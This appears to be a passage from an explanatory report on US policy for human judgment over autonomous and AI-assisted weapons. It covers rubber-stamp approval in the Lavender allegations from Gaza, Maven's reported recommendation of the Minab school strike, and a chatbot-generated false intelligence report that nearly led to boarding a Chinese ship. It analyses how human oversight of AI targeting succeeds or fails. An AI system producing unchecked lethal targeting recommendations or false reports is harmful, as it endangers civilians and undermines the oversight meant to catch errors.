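On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specify any change to the human-judgment rule or the definitions. Its general policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while making sure the technology is reliable, controllable and tested. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote more bluntly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

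The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December. Under the 2024 NDAA it must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so lawmakers could learn of a revision before the public does.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might close their bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary could cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had rushed into service. One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the current directive does not clearly cover.

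Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the nine-country experiment on aircraft identification, was in charge of the previous update at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he was less concerned about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 NDAA would prohibit lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that, to meet that standard, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene and take manual control, supply adequate monitoring data, and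 keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These clauses specify what the machine must make possible, but not what a person must do before approving a target. NOTUS likewise finds that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would involve. A sergeant could have a well-designed override button and never use it. The target records would at least help investigators reconstruct why the software proposed a target, and if the records also logged the time of each approval, investigators could see how long anyone had looked at the proposal.

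The committee also wants a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could do more for calibration than any of the bill's wording on judgment, because it could include cases where crews doubted a false label in time, which accident reports leave out. The bill would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

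Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war in Iran, as Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), and the dispute had little to do with AI. The vote to take it up was 50 to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212 eight days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems reports in *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* that the House bill separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Congress was still working on the legislation in early December, so the Senate clauses could yet change or be dropped.

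Others want to change the definitions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition makes people think of drones and missiles, even though the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs them. They would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they aren't trying to slow it down. Their definition would include a program that chose targets and sent drones to attack them. They expect it to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but it would still exclude software that waits for the sergeant's approval, because it covers only agents that can act without an operator.

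Tan prefers to tighten the existing definitions, starting with "specific target group". In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary explicitly excludes general classes of target, although Tan suggests that the directive may rule out broad targets such as "any armored vehicle" only by implication. The exclusion does not resolve the case of the scattered tanks.

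Tan's other request is closer to the sergeant's case. In the article, which Just Security published during the 90-day review, Tan urges the Pentagon to clarify which category covers AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. Assigning a category would not be enough, because AI labeled semi-autonomous would still be exempt from the senior review. The Pentagon could instead require that review for any software that proposes targets for lethal attack, or specify how much time and independent information an operator needs before an approval counts as selection. Either change would slow deployment, which NSPM-11 is meant to speed up.

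## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp: Gaza and Iran

### Four tests of a real review

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's recommendation without a check that could have led to refusal. In a log, a rubber stamp looks the same as a real approval, so an investigator has to find out whether the reviewer had enough time and evidence independent of the machine, whether they could refuse, whether a refusal would have stopped the strike, and whether a record shows how often reviewers refused.

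A strike on a building that has been in a target file for years can usually wait another day, but the extra time helps little if the reviewer spends it rereading the software's output. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 buildings and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer with separate evidence who catches 90 of the errors will leave 10 on the list, while one who relies on the same outdated database as the software will leave all 100, however long they look.

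Someone has to be able to refuse a target even when it is lawful and correctly identified. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether it should.

Outsiders can use records of refusals to judge whether reviewers are catching errors. If software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers refuse 1% of its proposals, they approve at least nine in ten of the wrong ones, even if every refusal was correct. A high refusal rate is less informative, because reviewers may be refusing proposals at random.

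### Two accounts of Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked these suspects so that the army could bomb them at home, often with their families.

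Ynetnews reports that, according to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and put its accuracy at 90%. Early in the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". That officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

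The IDF, Israel's armed forces, disputed this account to *The Guardian*, denying that it used any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the IDF's further restrictions. It said the army must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected outright the claim of a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

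| Test | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds per target | No figure |
| Independent evidence | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | Analysts must make an independent examination |
| Power to refuse | Officers checked that the target was male, but had sweeping approval to adopt the lists | No strike if expected civilian harm is excessive |
| Record of refusals | No figures | No figures |

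The IDF and the officers disagree about what the software does. They disagree less about human review, because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts of review could be true if units ignored the directives, or if senior officers relaxed them in the first weeks of the war. Logs of how long each review took and how many ended in refusal would resolve much of the uncertainty about review.

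Outsiders do not have those logs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims, including those in +972, unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. It adds that the evidence still suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked leading soldiers to attack civilians unlawfully.

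### What 20 seconds can check

Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people for possible attack. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could complete in three eight-hour shifts. If the software had misidentified 10% of the people, the list would contain 3,700 errors. These figures illustrate the scale of the review and are not a casualty count, because the public does not know how many people on the list the army attacked or whether the error rate was the same across the list.

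A check can reveal an error only if it tends to give different results for right and wrong targets. If software confuses a baker with a militant of the same name, checking that the target is male won't catch the mistake, because both are men. If all 3,700 misidentified people were men, the check would remove none of them and the error rate would stay at 10%. Even if one in ten were women, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 misidentified men on a list of 36,630, an error rate of 9.1%.

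The army could in principle have spent longer on each review. At half an hour each, 37,000 reviews would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Slower reviews would have given the army fewer approved targets in the first weeks of the war, so the decision about how long to spend on each one was partly a decision about the pace of bombing.

### Automation bias or a decision to accept errors

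If the officers' account is right, automation bias explains less than it might seem to. They reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten and approved its targets anyway, so their trust could have matched its average accuracy. But nobody required them to look for the errors, and an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets.

Several experts made a similar argument in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the technology was a problem but that how the army used it came down to "human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, said AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". The article also reports that Israeli officials loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and allowed more civilian deaths per strike. More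 scepticism about the software would not have changed those rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets the IDF's denial against critics who called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". Those critics also accuse the state of a deliberate policy that the software makes more efficient.

Automation bias could still have played a part. Even an officer who knows the average error rate may stop expecting errors after approving hundreds of names. Commanders can be biased too, and they overtrusted Lavender if they took 90% accuracy in one sample as proof that it would do equally well on every group of people it marked. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer at King's College London, told +972 that he was struck by how much autonomy and reliability the armed forces had given the technology.

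The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers overtrust the machine, better training or a warning beside uncertain names should reduce errors. If they know about the errors but have orders to keep going, the orders need to change, for example by setting a minimum standard of evidence. The officers' testimony points mainly to policy, because the army reportedly knew the error rate before it approved wide use and then did not require thorough checks. Automation bias may have added errors that nobody decided to accept. If the IDF's account is right, however, the army did require independent checks, and officers who looked only at a target's sex were breaking its rules.

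### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Most reports put the number of children killed at 120 or more.

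The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than four months later, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of its investigation. The findings were still unpublished in late October. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

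The public can check some facts without the inquiry. The New York Times (2026) established in a visual investigation that the school's site was originally part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards Navy base and was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a public website for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

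Accounts of what went wrong inside the military come from officials speaking to reporters, but they largely agree. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the note went unseen. Investigators identified the missed note and poorly connected military systems as the two central failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources add that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

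Maven's role is less clear. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. According to The Decoder, the system, which incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether the school had been one of those targets, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Central Command declined to comment at the time.

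Bloomberg has since reported that Maven did recommend the site, and that Pentagon investigators found overreliance on AI to be one cause of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's (2026) partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises these findings under a headline that mentions only AI. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

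All of this could be true at once. Maven may have recommended the school because a human-maintained database listed it as a naval facility, and a person may then have approved the strike. Petraeus's point does not settle whether that person could have noticed the mistake. Analysts can compare old and new satellite images of a site, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a review. Without one, people working from the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target, so their approval would have repeated the database's error even if they took their time.

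There was more time than the Patriot crews had. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old. An updated file would probably have helped more than a few extra minutes on the day of the strike. Policy may also have contributed, as it reportedly did in Gaza. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told ProPublica, which published the article, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. It is uncertain whether it would have caught this error.

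In September, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which builds Maven, had made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

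Public information can provide the independent evidence that the Minab review apparently lacked, because the school's website contradicted the database. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error there remains until a person fixes it. The new flags could also encourage errors of omission if reviewers start treating unflagged targets as verified.

It is also uncertain whether Maven has made strikes safer for civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

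### An error found before boarding

During the same war, US officials caught another AI error before anyone boarded a ship. In the spring, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were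 preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The officials had enough time to go back to the evidence and the authority to stop the operation. The error was also easier to find, because the chatbot had drawn a false conclusion from its sources and someone who read them could see the problem. At Minab the record itself was wrong, so rereading it would only have confirmed the target. A plan to board a Chinese ship probably also received more scrutiny than one site among hundreds on the first day of a bombing campaign.

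Even so, the check came only after the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer and the report had spread far enough that aircraft were launched. Using AI a second time probably made the error harder to spot, because the familiar format made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. One office could therefore check a similar report carefully while another didn't check it at all.
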